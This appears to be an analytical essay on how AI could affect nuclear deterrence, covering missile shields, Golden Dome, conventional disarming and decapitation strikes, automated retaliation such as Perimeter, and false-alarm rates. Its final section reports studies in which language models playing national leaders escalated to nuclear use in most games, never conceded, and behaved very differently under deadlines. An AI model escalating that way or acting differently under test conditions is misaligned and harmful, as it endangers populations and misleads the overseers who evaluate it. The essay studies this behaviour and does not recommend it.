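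Pimpale is far more optimistic about costs, estimating on a blog that AI could help a country deploy about 100,000 space interceptors for roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The physicist David Wright calculates that the part that hits the missile would weigh 95 kilograms with its fuel. Launching that part alone would cost about $400,000 at SpaceX's 2026 price of about $4,200 a kilogram, but less than $50,000 at the $500 a kilogram that some analysts expect from larger rockets. Pimpale's estimate therefore depends on cheap launches as well as cheap engineering.

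Submarine-launched missiles are the surviving weapons most likely to matter, and also the hardest for such a constellation to stop. A submarine can fire ten or more missiles in quick succession from one place and use up every interceptor within reach. Pimpale acknowledges this problem and proposes a larger constellation to address it. Missiles from mobile launchers are easier to stop because each launcher carries only one.

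### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a national missile shield. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on the programme now called Golden Dome, which was meant to defend against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower plan that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, set out in September. He intends to connect existing systems by 2028 to guard against a small state's missiles or a surprise attack on America's leaders. A second stage, with lasers and other new technology, would follow by 2035.

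Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, calculates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space interceptors account for most of the difference. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year. That fleet could engage ten intercontinental missiles at once. Launches make up less than 5% of its cost, so cheaper rockets alone would save little. Defense One (2026) reports that the CBO's total falls to $448 billion without the space interceptors.

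Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put space interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Twelve companies are competing to develop them, and flight tests should begin in 2027. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, officials have dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the software part of the contest, though SpaceX can still compete to build the hardware.

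Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. A draft Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* would provide $9.4 billion for 2027, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want a smaller defence budget, and IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of the programme.

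The CBO judged that Russia or China could overwhelm its imagined system with a full-scale attack. A Chinese planner would probably also ask what would happen after an American first strike. If only ten Chinese missiles survived, the system could engage about that many. The plan to protect American leaders is less threatening in itself because, like interceptors around missile silos, it preserves the ability to retaliate. But a rival cannot be sure that the United States will not expand the defence later.

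### Whether deterrence would survive

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether even AI that outperforms people at most work could end nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple, scattered and not networked together, and that physics limits how far a submarine's sound carries. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike is cost rather than physics. If he is right, the weapons' simplicity offers limited protection, since a large enough shield could stop a simple missile as well as a sophisticated one.

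Goldstein and Salib suggest a grimmer answer to missile defence. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which might produce enough smoke to ruin the climate for everyone. Interceptors could not prevent this, because the state would not need to launch any missiles. But the threat is hard to believe, because the state making it would be among the first victims. It might deter an attempt to destroy the country, but it would do little to deter anything less.

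### What a lagging state could do first

A large shield would be impossible to hide, as Pimpale notes, so a rival would have years to respond. The simplest response is to ensure that more weapons survive. In the example with 200 interceptors, fewer than one of 40 surviving warheads gets through on average. If the rival kept enough extra submarines at sea to save 200 warheads, about 90 would get through. Pimpale replies that a leader with much lower costs could outbuild such an expansion, but sending existing submarines to sea is much faster than building interceptors.

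A state can also evade missile defences. Vladimir Putin has suggested that the Sarmat missile could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding many American radars and interceptors. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, although Pimpale doubts that the torpedo works. Gliding warheads are harder to intercept because they manoeuvre, but they are heavy. By Pimpale's figures, a Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads or only three gliding ones.

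Soviet scientists considered many of these measures in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based shield. They favoured an "asymmetric response" of anti-satellite weapons and more varied missiles over building their own shield, and Chinese officials reportedly planned to copy that response. A rival state might be tempted to attack interceptor satellites while the constellation was still small, but this could start the war it feared. It might also try to sabotage the leading state's AI projects.

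The quickest response is to plan to launch on warning, which requires no new missiles or better AI. A government could adopt this policy as soon as it feared a future shield, so the risk of it firing on a false alarm could begin years before the shield could stop a missile.

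## Can conventional strikes disarm or decapitate a nuclear state?

A state that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack may now have to worry about conventional weapons too. For most of the Cold War, only a nuclear weapon could reliably destroy a silo or a deep bunker, because anything smaller had to land almost exactly on the target. Modern guided weapons are accurate enough to do that, and AI can help planners choose targets much faster. An attacker might use these weapons to disarm a rival, or to decapitate it by killing the leaders who would order retaliation.

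Attackers may also expect a milder response if they use conventional weapons. Trinkunas and Lin describe the worry that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, even one that had destroyed much of the victim's nuclear force. The victim would have good reason to hesitate, because firing its few remaining missiles would start a nuclear war against an opponent with an intact arsenal.

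In the earlier game of waiting and striking, a state that lost 60 units by striking first and 100 by being struck had a threshold of 60%. Suppose the state can now attack with conventional weapons, and believes there is a 50% chance that the victim will not reply with nuclear ones. If it would lose only 10 units without a nuclear reply, its expected loss from striking first falls to 35 units and its threshold to 35%. The threshold falls even if conventional weapons destroy no more missiles than nuclear ones would have, and even if the attacker is wrong about how likely the victim is to reply with nuclear weapons.

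### Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence-intelligence company Janes, describes how Ukraine's security service, the SBU, spent 18 months preparing. The SBU smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and sent them by truck, inside wooden containers, towards five air bases. The load meant for one base exploded on the way. For the other four, the container roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out and hit the bases.

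The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, including 11 bombers, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Russia stopped making these types of bomber in the early 1990s. The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* estimates that the attack, which used drones costing less than $1,000 each, put about 20% of Russia's combat-ready bombers of these types out of action.

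AI seems to have played a small part. The SBU said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025) found no support for claims that the drones were fully autonomous. The videos suggest that an open-source autopilot flew them to set points, where people took over and chose the targets. CEPA, a think-tank, reports that the pilots used Russia's mobile phone network and that there is no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach. Weaver thinks the next such attack could be fully autonomous, since the electronics would cost about $200 per drone. Other unprotected sites, including data centres, would also be vulnerable.

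Russia moved many of its surviving bombers to the Far East. According to The Insider, a mission against Ukraine from there takes about 23 hours of flying instead of four or five. The bombers nevertheless flew more often than before, and Russia's air attacks on Ukraine grew heavier.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allows for this after attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. That fits the idea that a victim will hesitate. But Russia still had its missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. A government that had lost most of those missiles in one morning would face a very different decision.

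### Iran's enrichment plants

Three weeks later the United States joined Israel's air campaign against Iran and bombed the plants where Iran enriched uranium. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* describes how seven B-2 bombers flew to Iran while others headed across the Pacific as a decoy. No Iranian fighters took off, and in about 25 minutes the seven bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on two sites, Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third, Isfahan.

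*'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025) gives the Pentagon's account of the strike on Fordow. In 2009 an American officer began studying photographs of construction inside the mountain there. He and a colleague worked on the problem for 15 years. They concluded early on that no existing American bomb could reach the plant, so they helped to develop one that could. The Pentagon credits this work, the crews and years of testing for the strike's result. It has also acknowledged using cyber operations, but nobody has documented a role for AI.

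Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants it hit. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far short of the 90% needed for a bomb. But The New Arab's *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely in Isfahan* reports that roughly 200 kilograms of it were probably still in tunnels at Isfahan, apparently the only target that escaped serious damage.

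Iran replied with missiles against an American air base in Qatar that most troops had already left, and a ceasefire followed. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026. The agency is also worried about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect.

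The attackers controlled the skies, had studied their main target for 15 years and faced no nuclear retaliation, yet the fate of enough uranium for several bombs was still uncertain 17 months later. That may be acceptable in a campaign meant to delay a weapons programme, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state could not accept the same uncertainty about finished weapons.

### Iran's leaders

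On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that a strike on a meeting in Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour. Later strikes killed many other political and military leaders. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites.

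AI's role in this campaign is much better documented. American planners used the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts information from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on a single map, marks possible targets using image-recognition software, and suggests which weapons could hit them. The system also used Anthropic's Claude, and The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that it proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

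In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS says the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day of strikes on Iran were ten times as many as was possible before Maven. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper says that AI cut some tasks from days to seconds, but that humans made all the final decisions about what to shoot.

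The CIA had tracked Khamenei's movements for months and learned of the meeting in advance, but officials have not said whether AI helped. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI with "frictionless decapitation", a claim that goes well beyond the public evidence.

On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American data was about nine years out of date. Klare reports that officials blamed human error, and that any role for AI is unclear. In the RUSI commentary, Burak Oktenli argues that the speed of targeting removed the pause in which someone would have checked the data. Planners using an old target list against nuclear forces might similarly bomb an empty garrison and miss the missiles.

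Killing Khamenei did not stop Iran from fighting. Iran fired missiles at Israel the same day. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader within little more than a week (O'Neill, 2026, *The war in Iran*). American officials said that Iranian missile attacks fell by 90% over the first ten days, but Iran had launched about 500 ballistic missiles by then. If even five of those had carried nuclear warheads, the fall in attacks would have come too late to prevent their launch. The war continued until the two sides agreed on a deal in June.

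### Why a nuclear state would be harder to disarm

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its response is weak evidence of what a nuclear state would do. The United States has bombed Iran twice since 2025 but has not bombed North Korea, which can retaliate with nuclear missiles. That difference may be evidence that deterrence works.

The campaign would also have been too slow to disarm a nuclear state. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, while missiles in silos can launch within minutes of an order, so a state losing its forces at that rate would have time to fire the rest. An attacker would try to hit everything in the first few minutes, but it might not have enough suitable weapons. A B-2 carries two of the bombs used at Fordow, so dropping one on each of the 110 silos at Hami in China would take 55 aircraft, and the United States has about 20. Smaller weapons might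 destroy a silo, which is much shallower than Fordow, but they would need to hit it almost exactly.

The closest precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American military leaders urged John F. Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They told him an air strike could destroy at most 90% of the missiles they knew about. He chose a blockade. American planners also did not know that Soviet forces had dozens of smaller nuclear weapons on the island. Modern surveillance might have found those weapons, but Kennedy would still have had to judge whether it had found them all.

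### Fear of decapitation

Decapitation aims to leave nobody able to order a launch, so that the attacker does not need to find every missile. Research on killing leaders gives this strategy little support. O'Neill cites Jenna Jordan's finding that older, larger and better organised militant groups tend to survive the loss of a leader, though Patrick Johnston found more evidence that such killings can help end conflicts. Pape (2026), in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos*, recalls that Russia killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in 1996 by tracing his satellite phone. Power passed to commanders who were more willing to escalate.

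These studies are mostly about whether a group or government collapses. An attacker facing a nuclear state instead needs a few hours in which nobody launches. A strike might paralyse a government for that long without bringing it down. But Iran fired back on the day it lost its supreme leader, and a nuclear state has even more reason to plan for such a loss.

*What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) points to a 2022 North Korean law under which the country's nuclear weapons are to launch automatically if an attack endangers their command and control. Bennett also doubts that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good as it was on Iran's. That may not reassure Kim Jong Un, who has seen two states locate and kill a well-guarded enemy leader.

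Even a small chance of decapitation can make war more likely, because a frightened leader may let more officers launch without new orders. Trinkunas and Lin include this among the likely responses to new conventional threats. If each officer has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one of ten officers acting independently will do so is nearly 10%. Killing the leader would then leave the officers able to launch but remove the person best placed to call off an attack.

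### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

An attacker can also threaten a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. James Acton examined this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). His main example of a system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces is the American satellites that detect the heat of missile launches.

In a conventional war with the United States over Taiwan, China would have a good military reason to disable American early-warning satellites, even if it had no intention of using nuclear weapons. These satellites would warn the United States of a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles and help American forces shoot them down.

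American leaders would see only that they were losing their warning system. China might also disable that system just before a nuclear attack, so American leaders could mistake a conventional operation for a nuclear one. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". In 2018 the US government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its warning systems, which makes the mistake more dangerous.

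The danger remains even if American leaders understand why China attacked. If the war later became nuclear, they would want to destroy Chinese missiles before launch and intercept the rest, and both tasks would be harder without the satellites. They might feel pressure to act before they lost more satellites. Acton calls the period before those further losses the "damage-limitation window". They might also fear that their own silos had become vulnerable, because without warning of an attack they could not launch their missiles before they were hit. If they put nuclear forces on alert for any of these reasons, China would have to decide whether the alert was defensive.

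An attack on a shared command network could have the same effect. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States attacked the network that directs conventional DF-26s, it might cut off the nuclear ones too. Chinese leaders could then reasonably conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them.

AI could make such accidents more common. According to Klare, Maven can list targets by type, such as radar stations, communications sites or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. A network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces would probably rank highly because many units depend on it. Someone would have to know about its nuclear role and remove it from the list, but the bombing of the school in Minab shows that outdated labels can go uncorrected for a long time.

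The war in Ukraine offers some reassurance. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that watches for nuclear missiles. American officials were alarmed, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had other radars, and it probably did not expect a nuclear attack, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. China could not so easily rule out a nuclear attack from the United States. States can reduce the danger by making each shared system less essential. Trinkunas and Lin suggest using many small satellites, so that losing a few would not leave a country blind.

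### Disabling missiles before launch

Other threats to a rival's missiles are deliberate. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for ways to stop a missile before it takes off, such as hacking, sabotage and bombing launchers. The phrase refers to a timeline, where earlier events appear further left. The New Republic traces it to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy sought cheaper ways to defend against missiles.

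If North Korea fired 20 single-warhead missiles at the United States, an average of 3.6 warheads would get past America's 44 interceptors, on the earlier assumptions. If sabotage stopped ten of the missiles from launching, the average would fall to 0.3.

To disable missiles before launch, the United States must find the launchers, penetrate their networks and keep weapons ready to hit them. It would make the same preparations for a first strike, so a rival has to trust it to wait until an attack is imminent. In 2019, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised an American missile defence review for treating attacks on launchers as part of missile defence, arguing that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

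It is also hard to know how well sabotage works, and neither side can be sure what it has achieved until the target state tries to launch a missile. According to The New Republic, sabotage hampered North Korean missile tests under Barack Obama, but new missiles often fail without any interference, and North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017.

AI's known role is predicting attacks. Rhombus Power, an American company with Air Force contracts, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. Its software made about 32,000 predictions of various kinds in 2023, and 78% were correct. That figure doesn't measure how well it would predict a nuclear launch, which is far rarer. Suppose a rival moves its launchers for exercises 1,000 times for every time it prepares to fire. If software flags 95% of real preparations but also 5% of exercises, fewer than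 2% of its alarms will be real.

Better prediction can also prevent an attack. Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. There is no public evidence that AI has disabled a nuclear missile or triggered an attack on one. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon gives lower priority to using AI for nuclear operations than for planning, intelligence and office work.

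### Conventional weapons as an alternative to nuclear ones

Precise conventional weapons may also help leaders avoid nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin argue that they give governments more non-nuclear ways to respond in a crisis. For example, the United States attacked Fordow with conventional weapons, but it once had only nuclear weapons that could threaten such a deep target. Similarly, a state whose airfields are attacked can use conventional weapons to destroy the attacker's airfields, so it does not have to choose between a nuclear response and none at all.

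This argument is strongest when the target has nothing to do with the rival's nuclear forces. A missile that can destroy an airfield may also be able to destroy a silo, and the rival cannot tell from the missile which one its owner plans to hit. Leaders may also attack more readily when they can do so without nuclear weapons. If only a nuclear bomb could have destroyed Fordow, the United States would probably not have attacked it.

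## Why might rivals hand military decisions to machines?

A government that could lose its missiles, leaders or communications within minutes may not want to wait for people to decide how to respond. Navies already let software fire at incoming missiles, because a ship's crew may have less than a minute to react. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said military AI was attractive because it could operate at "machine speed". But both sides may end up less safe if each automates because it fears the other will.

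### The automation trap

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to automate certain military decisions or leave them to people. If only one automates, it gains 10 units by reacting faster, and the other loses 10. Each automated system might also start a war by mistake, and because of that risk each side loses 4 units on average. The table gives the payoffs for one state, and the other faces the same choice.

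| | Rival relies on people | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State relies on people** | 0 | −14 |
| **State automates** | 6 | −8 |

Each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and each ends up with −8, although each would have had 0 if neither had automated. This prisoner's dilemma holds whenever the gain from being faster exceeds the harm from the accidents that a state's own system adds. If that harm rose from 4 to 12, a state would do better to rely on people even if its rival had automated.

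Guns that defend ships against missiles easily meet this condition, because speed matters a great deal and a mistake is unlikely to start a war. Nuclear launch is different, because a state gains little by being the first to automate it but might lose a lot if a rival could strike before the state's own leaders had decided how to respond. Suppose the faster side gains only 2 units while the slower side still loses 10. A state that automated alone would then get −2, so neither has a reason to go first. If one does automate, however, the other should follow, since it would get −8 by automating and −14 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both equilibria, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. With these figures, a state would automate if it saw more than a 25% chance that its rival already had.

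Such suspicions are hard to dispel. As Horowitz points out, nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. A state could also show inspectors a system that waits for human approval, then remove that step with a software update.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading systems reacting to one another helped wipe about $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and exchanges can suspend trading when something goes wrong. If two automated armies reacted to each other in a similar way, there would be no equivalent authority to stop the fighting.

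Fast conventional warfare could also affect nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes the fear that a state might be losing too quickly for its leaders to think properly about nuclear weapons. That fear could lead them to adopt launch on warning or let officers fire without further orders. However, he notes that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. A country's army can collapse in a week while its missile submarines remain unharmed, unless both depend on the same command network.

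### Retaliating before it is too late

A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. Detecting it, confirming the warning and reaching the president use up much of that time, so one who wants to retaliate before it lands may have ten minutes or less to decide. A government can avoid this rush by authorising officers in advance to fire under certain conditions, such as losing contact with the capital, but this leaves the decision to people who may know very little about what has happened. It can also go further and automate retaliation, so that a computer detects the attack and fires the missiles even if nobody is left to give an order.

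The Soviet Union came close to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. In most accounts, special rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. Historians disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, though some form of it may still operate.

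Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely in some ways. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. The system also responded to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than distant missile launches. But it relied on one official in a bunker, who would have been cut off from the government, to notice if something was wrong. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack.

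*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), also by Schwartz and Horowitz, notes that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build its own "dead hand". The usual argument is that faster and stealthier missiles could destroy the American command system before anyone gave an order. But a machine that waits for proof of an attack is useful only if some weapons survive it, and American submarines already ensure that some would. If the worry is that orders won't reach them, improving communications would be safer.

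### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

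Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. He may overstate the risk, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have had doubts. But they would have had only minutes to raise them, and relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

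Petrov had knowledge about how a nuclear war would probably begin that the satellites did not provide. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, warns that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether they are a threat. A modern language model could probably produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, but it would be much harder to establish how often the model would be right about a kind of alarm nobody had foreseen.

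### Why most alarms would be false

Real attacks are so rare that most alarms from a warning system would be false, as with software that predicts launches. Suppose a system never misses an attack but sometimes mistakes a harmless event for one. It examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches, fires and odd reflections, and a real attack happens once a century.

| Harmless events mistaken for an attack | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
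|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

The system in the first row correctly dismisses 99.9% of harmless events, but a government that launched automatically whenever the system raised an alarm would start a nuclear war after about a year, on average.

AI could move a warning system down the table. According to Agahi, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. It would be very hard to show that these tools were good enough for automatic launch. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one error per 100,000 harmless events, engineers would have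 to watch it handle about 300,000 without a mistake. If 1,000 such events occurred each year, that would take 300 years. Engineers could simulate the events instead, but they could only simulate the kinds they had thought of.

A second, independent sensor helps much more, as it does in the search for mobile launchers. If ground radar wrongly confirmed only one in 100 of the satellites' false alarms, the 100 in the first row would fall to one. But radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, so waiting for confirmation uses up several of the minutes a leader has to decide.

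A better detector can increase the danger if people stop questioning it. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99% of them, so on average 0.1 reach the country's leaders as apparent attacks. A new system gives only one false alarm in a decade, but officers are so used to it being right that they have only an 80% chance of catching the error. The average number reaching the leaders doubles to 0.2.

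### Trusting machines too much, then too little

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, builds his argument around this problem of trust. He expects users to trust a technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it more accurately once they have enough experience of it.

The early period is the most dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without looking for errors. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft partly because their crews trusted the system's mistaken identification. Horowitz also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when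 it contradicted instruments that were always right.

Too little trust in technology can also do harm. At the start of the American Civil War, Union generals preferred old muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A military that distrusted good warning software might similarly ignore evidence that an alarm was false. Horowitz accepts that a little too much doubt could help with missile warnings, since it guards against automation bias.

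The worst case is AI that is good enough to impress officials but still has serious flaws. Horowitz therefore thinks that either very fast or very slow progress could be safer than something in between, because developers would soon fix the flaws if progress were fast, and militaries would decide to wait if it were slow. Training also helps, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it.

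This account fits a technology that eventually stops changing quickly, as rifles did. AI companies now replace their models every few months, so officers may learn one model's weaknesses just as another arrives. They could easily transfer their trust to a new model that fails in different ways.

### Which states would take the risk

Automation can increase speed and endurance but make systems less reliable. Horowitz expects states that are sure of their second-strike capability to avoid that risk, because a state whose submarines will survive an attack has little need for extra speed. In the second version of the automation game, suppose secure submarines reduce a state's loss from being slower than its rival from 10 units to 1. If the rival automates, the state gets −5 by relying on people and −8 by automating too, so it no longer has a reason to follow.

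Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than secure ones do, and the available evidence broadly fits. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most sensitive nuclear roles, and in 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has taken more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo.

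The type of government may matter too. An autocrat who fears that officers will disobey a launch order might prefer software, and would probably regard someone like Petrov as a problem rather than a safeguard. Autocrats are also reluctant to give up control, but Horowitz suspects that distrust of their own people could eventually outweigh that reluctance.

He gives several reasons to expect caution from militaries in general:

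- Leaders want to keep control over whether a war escalates, so they have a strong reason not to commit themselves in advance to what a machine will do.
- Armed forces test their weapons heavily, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption in the United States.
- Officers increasingly understand that adversaries can hack or deceive AI, and they can train warning crews to question it.

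People also make deadly mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, so more software could sometimes make an accident less likely. It could give leaders more time as well. If software confirmed in one minute what used to take five, a leader would have four more minutes to think before reacting.

These are good reasons to doubt that any government will soon let a chatbot launch missiles, but they are less reassuring when a government is frightened. The Soviet Union valued control as much as any state, yet it built Perimeter, and Horowitz himself calls Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons a large caveat. AI could also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. A state that thinks its rival's AI can find its mobile launchers has more reason to automate its own response, and may know less than a richer state about doing so safely.

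### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate military decisions to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite ruinous retaliation. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Schelling compared this kind of bargaining to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve.

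Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The table shows how the automated threat changed respondents' answers.

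| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12 points higher | Higher | About 39% either way |
| **Support for defying the threat** | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| **Perceived chance of an accidental launch** | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

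In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. Overall support for using force remained between 42% and 47%. The second survey dropped a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, which may explain why the automated threat had a weaker effect on support for defiance in that survey.

It is puzzling that the MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, since they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from something so unprecedented. Each MP also read both versions, which may have encouraged them to notice and react to the difference. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), found that an explicit threat,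 automated or not, influenced MPs considerably more than an ambiguous one. Putin could therefore get much of the benefit of automation by making an explicit threat without it.

Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which spared Putin the hardest task, making his commitment credible. In a real crisis, NATO might suspect that he had kept a way to switch it off. If he somehow proved that he had not, NATO might back down. But NATO could use the same tactic, and if both sides committed themselves this way, neither could back down to prevent a conflict.

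### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it launch missiles, so researchers have begun to study what language models choose when they play national leaders or advise them. In two experiments from 2024, older models often escalated in invented conflicts, and they could be more aggressive than human experts in a war game between the United States and China.

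In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models declared their intentions and then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme than intended. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

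At least one model used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually in limited strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure. Even so, a military that tested a model only without time pressure might badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

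The game's rules partly explain the results. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model would fall behind if it made concessions, but it could use nuclear weapons, keep playing and might win. A real leader would also have to weigh the deaths of millions of people.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

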